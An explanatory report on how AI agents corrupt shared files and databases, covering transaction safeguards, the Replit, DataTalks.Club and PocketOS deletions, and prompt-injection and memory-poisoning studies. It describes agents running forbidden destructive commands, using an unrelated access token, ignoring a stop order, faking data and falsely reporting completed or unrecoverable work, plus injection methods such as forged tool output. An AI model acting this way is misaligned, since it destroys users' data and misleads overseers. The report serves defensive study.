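# State corruption by AI agents acting on shared files and databases: transactions, idempotency and audit logs as safeguards

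## Shared data, tool calls and transactions: the basics

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are programs that search a mailbox, query a database, edit a file or send a payment. Many of these calls change shared state. State is whatever a system currently holds, such as the contents of a file or the rows of a database table, and it is shared when more than one person or program relies on it. Sometimes an agent makes a bad call because its reasoning is mistaken or because someone has planted misleading text in the material it reads. The receiving system may carry out the call anyway and corrupt the state, which means leaving data wrong, incomplete, duplicated or missing.

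Database engineers developed many of the relevant defences decades ago, for programs that crash halfway through a job or interfere with each other. The engineers mostly assumed that the commands came from a trusted application. An agent composes its commands as it goes, so although some of the old guarantees still hold fully, others protect against less than they seem to.

### The refund example

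In this invented example, a company's billing software has charged each of 40 customers $25 twice on a single invoice, and the customers have complained by e-mail. An agent must correct the errors. It reads the complaints, finds the double charges in a database of 12,000 invoices, marks those invoices as refunded, updates a spreadsheet that the finance staff also edit, asks an outside payment service to return $25 to each customer, and e-mails a confirmation. A correct run pays out $1,000, changes 40 invoices and leaves the other 11,960 unchanged.

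### How text becomes a change

A language model produces only text, so the software around it, called the runtime, carries out actions. The runtime gives the model the task and a list of available tools. To use a tool, the model generates a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and supplies its arguments. The runtime reads the call, executes it with the login and permissions the operator has set up, and adds the result to the text the model receives next. This loop repeats until the model generates a final message. Any action in the loop that changes state, including deletion, is a write.

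For one of the 40 customers, the agent might send the database this command:

```
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'refunded' WHERE customer_id = 3117;
```

The database checks that the table and columns exist, that the login has permission to update them, and that the new values break no declared rule. Then it changes every matching row. Suppose customer 3117 has six invoices and only one includes the double charge. The command marks all six as refunded. It is well formed and would have been right for a customer with a single invoice. The complaint e-mail shows that only one invoice should be refunded, but the database never receives that e-mail.

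Trouble can also arise on the way back. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a tool call with four elements (*a*, *r*, *S*, *S′*): the action sent, the response received, and the true state of the world before and after. The agent sees only *r*. Agent software commonly treats *r* as a faithful account of the step from *S* to *S′*, and the researchers list four situations in which it is not:

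- The connection times out after the service has already begun or finished the work.
- The change has gone through, but a check made straight afterwards still returns the old value.
- The service completes only part of a compound request, and may still return a success code.
- Another writer has changed the data since the agent last looked, so the action fails although it fitted what the agent had read.

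In the refund task, a timeout from the payment service therefore leaves open whether the customer has the money.

### Five forms of corruption

| Form | What has happened to the data | In the refund task |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | A record holds incorrect content | The agent records a refund of $20 for a customer who is owed $25 |
| Partial change | Some of the writes that belong together took effect and others did not | The run stops after 22 customers, and 18 are still waiting |
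| Duplicate | The same action took effect more than once | The agent repeats a payment request after a timeout, and the customer receives $50 |
| Lost update | One writer erased another's correct write | A clerk adds a note to the spreadsheet, and the agent saves its older copy over it |
| Destruction | Data that someone still needs is gone | The agent deletes the records of the double charges before it has paid the refunds |

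A single mistake can produce several of these at once. A lost update differs from the others because every value the agent wrote may be correct. The agent's error was to rely on a stale read, a value that had changed since the agent read it. With destruction, the severity often depends on the order of the steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a study of where agents fail on long tasks, includes a database migration in which the agent drops the backup before the data transfer is complete, so there is no backup to restore when the migration fails.

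### Damage that raises no alarm

Some damage shows immediately. If a bad command empties the invoice table, the billing page breaks within minutes, and staff can stop work and restore a backup. Silent damage triggers no error. Suppose the agent marks the wrong invoice as refunded. The month-end report then includes the wrong figure, and an accountant uses it to plan next quarter's spending. By the time someone notices, staff have to correct the report and the spending plan as well as the invoice.

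An agent's final report often doesn't reveal that its task has failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 test runs in which agents built on eight leading models handled simulated customer-service requests, and a program compared the final state with the correct one. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of these, about 36% of the failures and 6% of all runs, the agent still ended by reporting a completed action, such as a refund that the database had no record of. Advani classified the closing messages by matching phrases, and human readers agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

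The share was 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could also check the state of things. Advani reads this as a hint that independent checking reduces false claims, though one such setting is not enough to establish the cause.

Silent errors also accumulate when each step starts from the output of the last. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having them edit real documents and then reverse each edit, so that a perfect editor would return the original. In one task, the model split an accounting ledger into separate files by category and then merged them back. After 20 such edits, three leading models of early 2026 had lost or altered an average of 25% of the content. About 80% of the loss came from a few severe failures, with single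 drops of ten points or more. Weaker models mainly deleted material, while the strongest mainly altered it, which can be harder to spot.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, by the same researchers, describes the test behind these figures as a stress test, with little human checking between steps and a simple tool set-up that does not represent production systems. Python files lost less than 1% on average. The 25% is best read as a measure of what unattended chains of edits can do to a document, not as the rate to expect in an ordinary office.

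Evidence from live systems is more limited. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of silent failures in one working agent system. Thousands of automated tests prevented none of the new kinds of incident, and the best way to detect failures was for a person to read the output.

### Transactions and the four guarantees

A database's main defence is the transaction, a group of operations that take effect together or not at all. Suppose that for each refund, the company's database must mark the invoice as refunded and add a line to a refund ledger. Without a transaction, if the connection drops between these two changes, the invoice shows a refund that the ledger lacks. Inside a transaction, the database treats both changes as provisional until it receives a commit, the command that makes them final. A rollback discards them.

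Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, gave the transaction three properties: atomicity, consistency and durability. Haerder and Reuter (1983), in *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery*, coined the acronym ACID for these three properties plus isolation. The *Transactions* chapter in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, explains most of them with a transfer between two bank accounts. In the refund task, the four properties work as follows.

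- Atomicity: the invoice change and the ledger line both take effect, or neither does.
- Consistency: the database refuses a transaction whose result would break a declared rule, for instance that every ledger line must refer to an existing invoice.
- Isolation: a finance report that runs at the same moment does not see the invoice change without the ledger line. Databases offer this protection in several strengths, and the weaker settings let some kinds of interference through.
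- Durability: once the database has confirmed the commit, the refund record survives a crash.

Unless a program opens a transaction explicitly, PostgreSQL treats each statement as its own transaction and commits it immediately if it succeeds. An agent that sends 40 separate updates and stops after 22 has therefore committed 22 changes that a rollback can no longer undo. The job is left partly done because only the individual updates were atomic.

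### What the guarantees leave out

All four guarantees also hold for a mistaken transaction. If the agent picks the wrong 40 invoices, atomicity ensures that all 40 wrong changes take effect together, isolation hides them until they do, and durability then preserves them. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) uses the phrase "undesired durability" for contaminated state that persists in this way.

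Gray described consistency as "a correct transformation" of state, but a database can check a write only against rules that someone has declared. The basic rules are data types, which are coarse. PostgreSQL's *Constraints* gives the example of a product price, which should be positive. No standard data type accepts only positive numbers, so the designer has to declare that rule separately. The refund company could likewise declare that a refund must be above zero and no larger than the invoice total. A refund of $2,500 on a $25 invoice would then fail, but a refund of $20 would pass, and so would a refund of $25 to a customer who had never complained.

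Other rules are difficult to declare. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026) points out that most databases handle rules about a single row, unique values and references between tables, but few rules that span many rows, such as a limit of five students per adviser. Companies usually put such rules in the application, the program through which staff normally reach the data. An agent that sends commands straight to the database bypasses the application and every rule in it.

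Kalumin and Deshpande tested whether models would supply the missing checks themselves. They took six rules that the database did not enforce, described a specific write for each, and asked two 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, to produce the command five times. When the prompt left the rules out, none of the 60 commands contained a check. When the prompt listed all six rules, the results were mixed:

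- 40 commands made the write conditional, so that a violation would change nothing and raise no error. The caller would have to count the affected rows to find out.
- 15 ran a check and raised an error on a violation, though a check of this kind can fail when two writers act at the same moment, unless the command also includes suitable locks.
- 4 had no check, and one response was empty.

The test was narrow, with only six rules on one small database, and the researchers judged the commands by reading them. Still, the first result is unsurprising, because nobody had given the models the rules. The second result matters more to anyone who plans to rely solely on putting the rules in the prompt.

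Even a full set of declared rules covers only the hazards its designer foresaw. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, describe an agent that replans a family's Thanksgiving pickups after a flight delay. The new schedule is valid in form, but it assumes off-peak driving times during rush hour and leaves out the grandmother's pickup. An ordinary transaction system would commit it. Chang and Geng's remedy is to check each proposed change against stated rules before it can become a transaction, and they state that their guarantees hold only relative to those rules. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, go further and redefine all four transaction guarantees to cover the meaning of the agent's task. Under either approach, a person or system outside the database has to specify what the task is meant to achieve.

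### Effects outside the database

Also, a rollback can only undo changes within the system that performs it. The refund database can discard its own provisional changes, but it cannot recall a payment or an e-mail. *Cordon* (2026), a transaction design for agents, separates local changes, which the system can undo, from external effects, which may be irreversible once released. The system must therefore delay, audit or compensate for external effects. Compensation is a new action that offsets the old one. If the agent has paid a customer twice, the company can ask for $25 back, but the customer may already have spent it.

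An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. Setting an invoice's status to "refunded" is idempotent. Subtracting $25 from a balance is not, and neither is an ordinary payment request, so the timeout in the refund task is dangerous. If the agent does nothing after the timeout, the customer may go unpaid, and if it tries again, the customer may receive $50. Many services accept an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request, so that a repeat with the same key produces no additional payment. The key does not protect against errors in the request itself, such as naming the wrong customer.

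## How an agent's own mistakes damage data

First-hand accounts are detailed enough to reconstruct three accidents with coding agents, at SaaStr in July 2025, DataTalks.Club in February 2026 and PocketOS in April 2026. In each, an agent working for its legitimate user deleted a live database, and there is no mention of planted instructions in any of the accounts. Each accident also depended on logins, files or default settings that were in place before the agent started and let one mistaken command reach live data. Models will continue to make some mistakes, but operators can change the setup that gives those mistakes access to live data.

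### SaaStr and Replit, July 2025

Replit is an online service where a user describes an application in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs the code. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with it. The app's database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not to change anything without permission. According to SaaStr, the agent then received empty results from some database queries and ran destructive commands on the live data.

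The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) recounts the incident from Lemkin's posts. On 18 July he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and then found his database deleted. The fake data, which included 4,000 records of invented people, was a separate fault from the deletion. On 20 July he tried another freeze, and the agent violated it within seconds.

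The agent erred by running destructive commands that its user had forbidden. The commands could do harm because Replit then gave each app a single database for both development and live use, which Lemkin's team had not realised. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but none of them changed which commands the agent's login could run on the database.

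Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. SaaStr describes the false statement as an attempt at concealment. TechTarget reports a simpler explanation from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". That would be enough to explain the false statement, since a model without the documentation can still generate a confident answer.

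The Stack was sceptical of the whole story. It noted that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes, that "production" was an overstated term for a project a few days old, and that Lemkin never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. The missing prompts are the more serious problem, because without them nobody else can check which instructions the agent had when it ran the commands.

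Replit responded by separating the two databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported the change while it was still in beta. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database.

### DataTalks.Club and Terraform, February 2026

Terraform is a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure, such as servers, networks and databases, from a written configuration. It lists the resources it manages in a state file and compares the configuration with that list to determine what to change. The command `plan` shows the proposed changes, `apply` carries them out, and `destroy` deletes everything on the list.

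Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site with free data-engineering courses. He described the loss of its database in his newsletter, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. Together they give this sequence:

1. Grigorev wanted to host a second website. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, he added it to the Terraform project that already ran the course platform. His agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, advised him to keep the two separate, and he overruled it.
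2. At about 10 p.m. on 26 February he had the agent run Terraform on a new laptop. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform started from an empty list and planned to create about a hundred resources, where he expected five or six. He had turned off permission prompts, and the agent was already applying the plan by the time he took in the number. He stopped it partway.
3. He told the agent to delete only the new duplicates and leave production alone. It began removing them through Amazon's command-line tool.
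4. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the clean-up. Grigorev thought this sensible and let it run. Terraform deleted everything on its list, including the database, the network and the load balancers.

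Before step 4, the same command would have been a reasonable way to remove the duplicates. Swapping the file changed what the command would delete, and the agent ran it without comparing the new list with the resources it had been told to delete. Fortune (2026) described the root cause as a small set-up mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also required the swapped file and a person's consent.

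Several conditions made the error so damaging. One state file covered both the old platform and the new site, nothing protected the database from deletion, and Amazon's automatic snapshots disappeared along with the database. A human watched the decisive step, but he shared the agent's outdated understanding of the situation. Grigorev told Rootly that he does not blame Claude. He also said that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run `destroy`, so the agent did contribute to the accident.

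Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows, part of two and a half years of coursework.

### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a version of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. The request deleted the volume, or virtual disk, that held the production database. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published this account a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

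Railway's side of the story comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, who confirms both the request and the source of the token. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or had given it that token for the task, and it did not establish what was on the disk. These were the agent's errors. Abdelwahab also describes three conditions on Railway's side:

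- The token gave access to everything in the account. Crane had created it to manage web domains, and he writes that nothing warned him of its reach. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the sign-up steps did not make the choice obvious.
- A deletion through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. The same deletion through the programming interface, the route that scripts and agents use, took effect at once.
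- The deletion also spread to the backup entries, so the backups looked unavailable.

The difference between the dashboard and the programming interface was publicly known. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee explains that deletions through the programming interface are immediate and permanent. The visible part of the exchange does not mention an agent. Any careless script could have caused the same loss, and Railway fixed the problem only after the PocketOS case. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a notice of 1 May, extends the 48-hour window to the programming interface.

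The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, and AI Incident Database's *Railway API* also gives 24 April. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

The reports differ more seriously on what PocketOS lost. In his first post, Crane wrote that the newest backup he could use was three months old. Rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping them rebuild schedules from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware called the restoration "apparently in full". The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes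 PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. The claim that PocketOS permanently lost three months of data is based on information from the first weekend.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. A model generates such an answer as it does any other text, from the conversation so far, which by then included the deletion and a demand for an explanation. Some of the answer can be checked against other evidence, such as the statement that nobody had requested a deletion. The agent may also have made the guess about staging, but the only evidence for that is the answer itself. The agent quoted a rule against destructive actions as one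 it had broken, but that rule forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of files, and a request to delete a cloud disk is not a git command. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's statement that it had "panicked".

### Later cases in 2026

A more recent accident destroyed files instead of a database. A developer had given Claude Code eleven repair jobs on copies of his files, with instructions to leave the originals alone. Ten went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but lead to another location on the disk, in this case the live files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the agent wrote its own clean-up script, which protected the top-level junctions but not those nested further down. In 103 seconds the script removed 55,550 files, of which 48,218 were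 live and the rest belonged to the old test copy. It also destroyed the versions stored in the local git repository, and the developer had no copy elsewhere.

The technical details of this account are plausible, but its only source is a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A second article, TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, draws on the same post, so it does not corroborate the account.

Two other cases are less thoroughly reported. 24 Канал's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports that an assistant called OpenClaw behaved correctly when Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried it on a test mailbox. On her real mailbox, it began to delete and archive hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production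 database for a test one, and that backups recovered only part of the data. If that is right, a newer model made the same kind of mistake as the agents of 2025.

### DELEGATE-52: damage from long chains of edits

Laban and colleagues measured damage that is harder to notice than a deleted database. They used DELEGATE-52, the round-trip editing test behind the 25% figure mentioned earlier. It covers 52 fields of work, from accounting and genealogy to crystallography and music notation. Six work environments were planned for each field, and the test has 310 in total. Each environment contains a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), five to ten editing tasks, and some related documents that the tasks do not require.

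One task, for example, converts a ledger's amounts to euros and back. The model makes each edit in a fresh session, so it cannot simply remember the original. The researchers then compare the result with the starting document:

RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*ₖ⸝₂)

Here *s* is the original, *ŝ*ₖ⸝₂ is the version that comes back after *k* edits, or *k*/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, which the results give as a percentage. The researchers wrote a separate program for each field that extracts the meaningful parts and weights them. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Counting changed characters would be misleading, because changing "200 g of butter" to "0.2 kg" keeps the meaning, while changing it to "800 g" ruins the recipe. A loss of 25% means a fall of 25 points on this scale, not that a quarter of the words are wrong.

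The table gives results for six of the 19 models. The last column shows the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
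| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The 25% figure comes from the first three models. All 19 lost about 50 points on average. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20, so a short trial is a poor guide to performance on a long job. The researchers call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. Seventeen of the 19 models met that standard for Python code, the only field where most did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best overall, met it in 11 of 52 fields.

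Further experiments with smaller groups of models show what makes the damage worse. GPT 5.4 ended with a score of 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000 tokens. Removing the irrelevant documents raised its final score from 71.5 to 77.8. In a longer chain of 100 edits, its score fell below 60 and was still declining. Models did worse on tasks that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging it, than on local changes.

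In the main experiment, the models had no tools and wrote out each edited file themselves. When the researchers gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, all four did worse, by an average of six points. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. Running code lets a model change one line and leave the rest of a file untouched, but the models often still rewrote files by hand. They also had more text to process when using tools. The set-up was basic, so a better one might still improve results.

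The score compares only the first and last versions of a document, so it does not measure the quality of the intermediate version. If a model converts a ledger to euros and back at the same wrong exchange rate, the final ledger matches the original even though the euro figures were wrong. The test also excludes jobs that a short program could do entirely, such as sorting a spreadsheet, where tools would help most.

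The 19 models date from March 2026 or earlier, and later flagship models may well do better. Within the GPT family, the final score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so the percentages will soon be out of date. The method is easier to reuse, because the researchers have released the test and an operator can run the same kind of round trip on copies of their own documents.

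### What agents report after the damage

In Advani's simulated tests, described earlier, about a third of the failed runs ended with the agent reporting a completed action. The agents' reports in the accidents were less consistent. Replit's agent was wrong about recovery. When Grigorev asked where the database was, his agent correctly answered that it had been deleted. The agent that followed the Windows junctions reported the damage unprompted and told the developer to stop and read. An alarming report is therefore no more reliable than a reassuring one, and the reader has to check either against the system itself.

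A false report of permanent loss can itself cause damage, because people stop looking for the data. SaaStr writes that the agent's statement nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged it had he known what he knows now. Amazon's console and Railway's dashboard were also misleading. The console did not show Grigorev the snapshot that saved his database, and the dashboard made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. In all three accidents, the data was recovered after first appearing unrecoverable.

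A second model is an imperfect check for damage. When Laban and colleagues used GPT 5.4 to judge whether two versions of a document had the same meaning, its verdicts agreed only moderately with those of the purpose-built programs.

### The errors that recur

| Error | Where it occurred | What someone could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong environment | At SaaStr, a development session acted on live data | Which database the session's connection actually reaches |
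| Guessed scope | The clean-up script followed junctions into live files; the PocketOS agent gave a guess as its own explanation | The full list of what the command would delete |
| Missing or outdated state information | At DataTalks.Club, the state file was first absent and then replaced | Whether Terraform's list matched the resources meant for deletion |
| Accumulating edits | DELEGATE-52 | The current document against the original, as well as against the previous version |
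| False report afterwards | At SaaStr, the agent ruled out a rollback that worked | The provider's documentation, or a trial restore |

In the first three rows, the software did what the command specified, but the agent was wrong about what a connection, folder or file name pointed to. Better wording of the command would not have revealed the mistake. An operator can test for this before going live by setting up a dummy "production" database and leaving its password in an unrelated file, as at PocketOS. The operator then gives the agent a routine task in the test system with a login that fails. If the dummy has changed afterwards, or its access log shows an attempt, the real database is not safe either. A single clean run proves little, so the operator needs to repeat the test many times with different tasks.

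### Why these cases give no error rate

These reports do not show how often agents damage data, because they do not include a denominator, such as the number of sessions in which an agent had write access. The count of incidents is also unreliable. A founder whose database was deleted has good reason to post about it, but a firm that finds the mistake in its own logs may keep quiet, and errors that nobody notices go unreported. The public record therefore leans towards sudden deletions and contains little about the silent errors that DELEGATE-52 measures.

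Many accounts also come from people with a stake in the explanation. Crane had contacted lawyers when he published his, and Abdelwahab was defending a hosting company and describing its products. Madden (2026) writes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that agents "keep wiping production databases", and the post promotes a new version of his company's database tool. The technical details in these accounts can still be right, and in the PocketOS case the customer and the provider agree on the decisive request. But an operator cannot judge from the number of such posts, or of articles repeating them, whether an agent makes these mistakes more often than the staff who would otherwise do the work.

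## How planted text leads an agent to make harmful writes

An outsider can use prompt injection to deliberately cause damage similar to that of the accidents described so far. The outsider places text in a document, e-mail, web page or database record, and an agent later reads it and follows it as an instruction. The outsider doesn't need a password because the agent already has one.

### From one e-mail to 12,000 invoices

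Suppose one of the complaints in the refund task comes from someone who wants to disrupt the company's billing. Below an ordinary complaint, the e-mail contains a passage that looks like a notice from the finance department about the status of all invoices. The run then goes as follows:

1. The agent opens the e-mail with its mailbox tool, and the runtime adds the full text to what the model receives next.
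2. The model now has the operator's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's e-mail in one stretch of text. It has to infer which parts are instructions.
3. It treats the planted passage as part of the job and generates a database command.
4. The runtime sends the command with the agent's own login.

```
UPDATE invoices SET status = 'paid';
```

Unlike the earlier command, this one doesn't specify a customer, so it applies to all 12,000 rows. Customers who still owe money disappear from the list of unpaid invoices, and the company stops asking them to pay.

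The database commits the change at once because the update passes its checks. The login is genuine and has permission to change that column, "paid" is an allowed status, and the command breaks no declared rule. The same command would be correct if every customer had paid. The database does not have the e-mail, so it cannot distinguish this update from one that the finance department ordered.

The mistake happened in step 3, when the model read untrusted content as an instruction. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "instruction boundary collapse". No other part of the system has to malfunction. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) likewise notes that an attacker who controls the model's decisions can misuse powerful tools without exploiting any flaw in their code.

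### Immediate harmful writes

The 12,000-row update is an immediate harmful write, because the agent reads the text and does the damage within the same task. Some recent models resist this well. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried 935 planted instructions on an agent running GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated work environments that includes e-mail, banking and cloud files. With no defence beyond the model's own training, about two of the attacks (0.2%) succeeded.

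Other models are less resistant. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an average success rate of 8.8% for immediate attacks on seven models. The rate was 3.7% for GPT-5.4 and 24.1% for Gemini-3-Flash. A low rate against a fixed set of attacks is only partly reassuring, since a real attacker can revise the text and try again. *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, notes that defences that look effective against fixed attacks can fail once the attacker adapts.

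An operator can also catch this update fairly easily, for example by limiting how many rows one command may change. A single wrong value in a routine refund is much harder to notice.

### False values in otherwise correct writes

In this case, the agent does the job it was given, with the right tool, but one of the details is false. Choi and colleagues describe the difference by dividing what the model receives into instructions *I*, trusted data *T* and untrusted data *U*. In an e-mail, the mail system supplies the sender's address, which belongs to *T*, while anyone can write the body, which belongs to *U*. The attacker adds some text *A* to *U*. If the model mistakes it for an instruction, the output is almost the same as if the operator had written it:

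LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, (*T*, *U*))

If the model mistakes the text for trusted data, the instructions stay as they were and the facts change:

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*))

The second mistake is possible because tools return data as text, with punctuation marking where one field ends and the next begins. An attacker can imitate that structure inside the body of an e-mail, so that the model processes part of it as a second e-mail from a different sender. A conventional program would treat the imitation as body text, but a model infers structure from what is likely, so a rough imitation can be enough. In the refund task, the agent might treat the fake e-mail as the finance manager's confirmation of a different invoice number, and refund that invoice.

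Of 108 attacks of this kind, 49.1% succeeded against the same GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted nearly all the planted instructions. Choi and colleagues demonstrated the method on commercial coding agents too. In one case, the description of a proposed code change contained forged output from the tool that fetches the code, showing a harmless version. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI reviewed that version and merged the change without reading the actual code, which was malicious. All three asked the user for approval before merging, but the explanation they displayed was based on the forged output.

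### Poisoned records that act later

The harm from planted text can also be delayed. Suppose the complaint says where to send this customer's future refunds, and the agent copies that into the notes on the customer's record. The current refund is correct. A month later, when the original e-mail may be gone, another agent reads the notes, mistakes them for company information and sends a payment to the wrong account.

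*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with stored cross-site scripting, an older attack in which a website saves harmful code and later runs it in another visitor's browser.

Li and colleagues tested such delayed attacks on seven models, using 1,896 cases. In each delayed case, the agent received a tool result containing planted text while handling one request. The text could then take effect during a second, harmless request. Between the requests, the researchers kept the text in the session (the running conversation), in a memory that the agent searches, or in "skills", which are written procedures that the agent saves and reuses. They also varied what was planted and included a comparison in which the attack had to work immediately. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful steps with the harmful values.

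| Planted text | Immediate | Kept in session | Kept in memory | Kept in skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to act on later | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to ask the user for missing details, then act | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

The figures are averages over the seven models. The researchers give an overall rate of 45.6% for false facts, which includes the immediate attacks. The average for the three kinds of storage alone is 56%. Testing only immediate attacks can be very misleading. False facts succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 0.7% of immediate attacks, but in 63.3% of cases where it had saved them as a skill.

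In a simulated online shop, Qwen3.5-Flash asked for confirmation before deleting a product when the attack was immediate. But when the false information was already in the conversation, the model carried out the user's request to remove a discontinued product using the product number the attacker had supplied. The choice of tool looked right because the user had asked for a deletion.

In this experiment, another model simulated the output of most tools, so the researchers repeated the attack in OpenCode, a working coding agent, with real files and SQLite databases in isolated test folders. The attack succeeded in 40.0% of 150 tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2. For false facts alone, the rates were 60% and 74%.

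Xie and colleagues also found that agents were more susceptible to false facts, in a test of 486 cases with five models. After planting the text, they started a new session and kept only the stored data. On average, the agent saved the planted content in 77.4% of cases. A later session loaded it in 86.3% of those, and the loaded content changed the agent's behaviour 64.6% of the time. The whole attack succeeded in 41.9% of cases. It succeeded in 73.6% of cases with a false fact and 6.8% of those that tried to change the agent's preferences.

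The damage may not be visible in the finished work. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an expense report that names Northstar Travel as the company to reimburse. An imported note tells the agent to use Harbor Clearing in future summaries, and somebody later removes the note. In a new session, the agent writes a complete summary that names Harbor Clearing as the recipient. Once an agent had stored a rule from outside material, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the agent and model. In an average of 56% of later tasks, it followed the rule, completed the task and showed no sign of unusual behaviour. The first session explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, so these figures are a better guide to what happens after a rule is stored than to how often agents store one.

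### How likely a stored record is to do harm

All these tests include a later request that the planted text can affect, but ordinary work may not. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which tested agents that take actions, a poisoned memory came up in 94–98% of later requests on a related subject but only 13–18% of those on an unrelated one. The full attack succeeded in 3–66% of related cases and 0–5% of unrelated ones. A general assistant would often face the lower rates, whereas an agent that processes refunds all day handles almost nothing but related requests.

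Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, planted one piece of text and then had an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna work through a series of ordinary tasks. Across five memory systems, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 8–21% of later tasks. Text revised to suit each memory system raised the share to 9–46%. The share fell to 0–5.3% when the tasks covered several kinds of work and the memory already held about 50 conversations. Even so, with one memory system, Memora, the attack worked at least once in 45% of the runs, though in only 5.3% of tasks.

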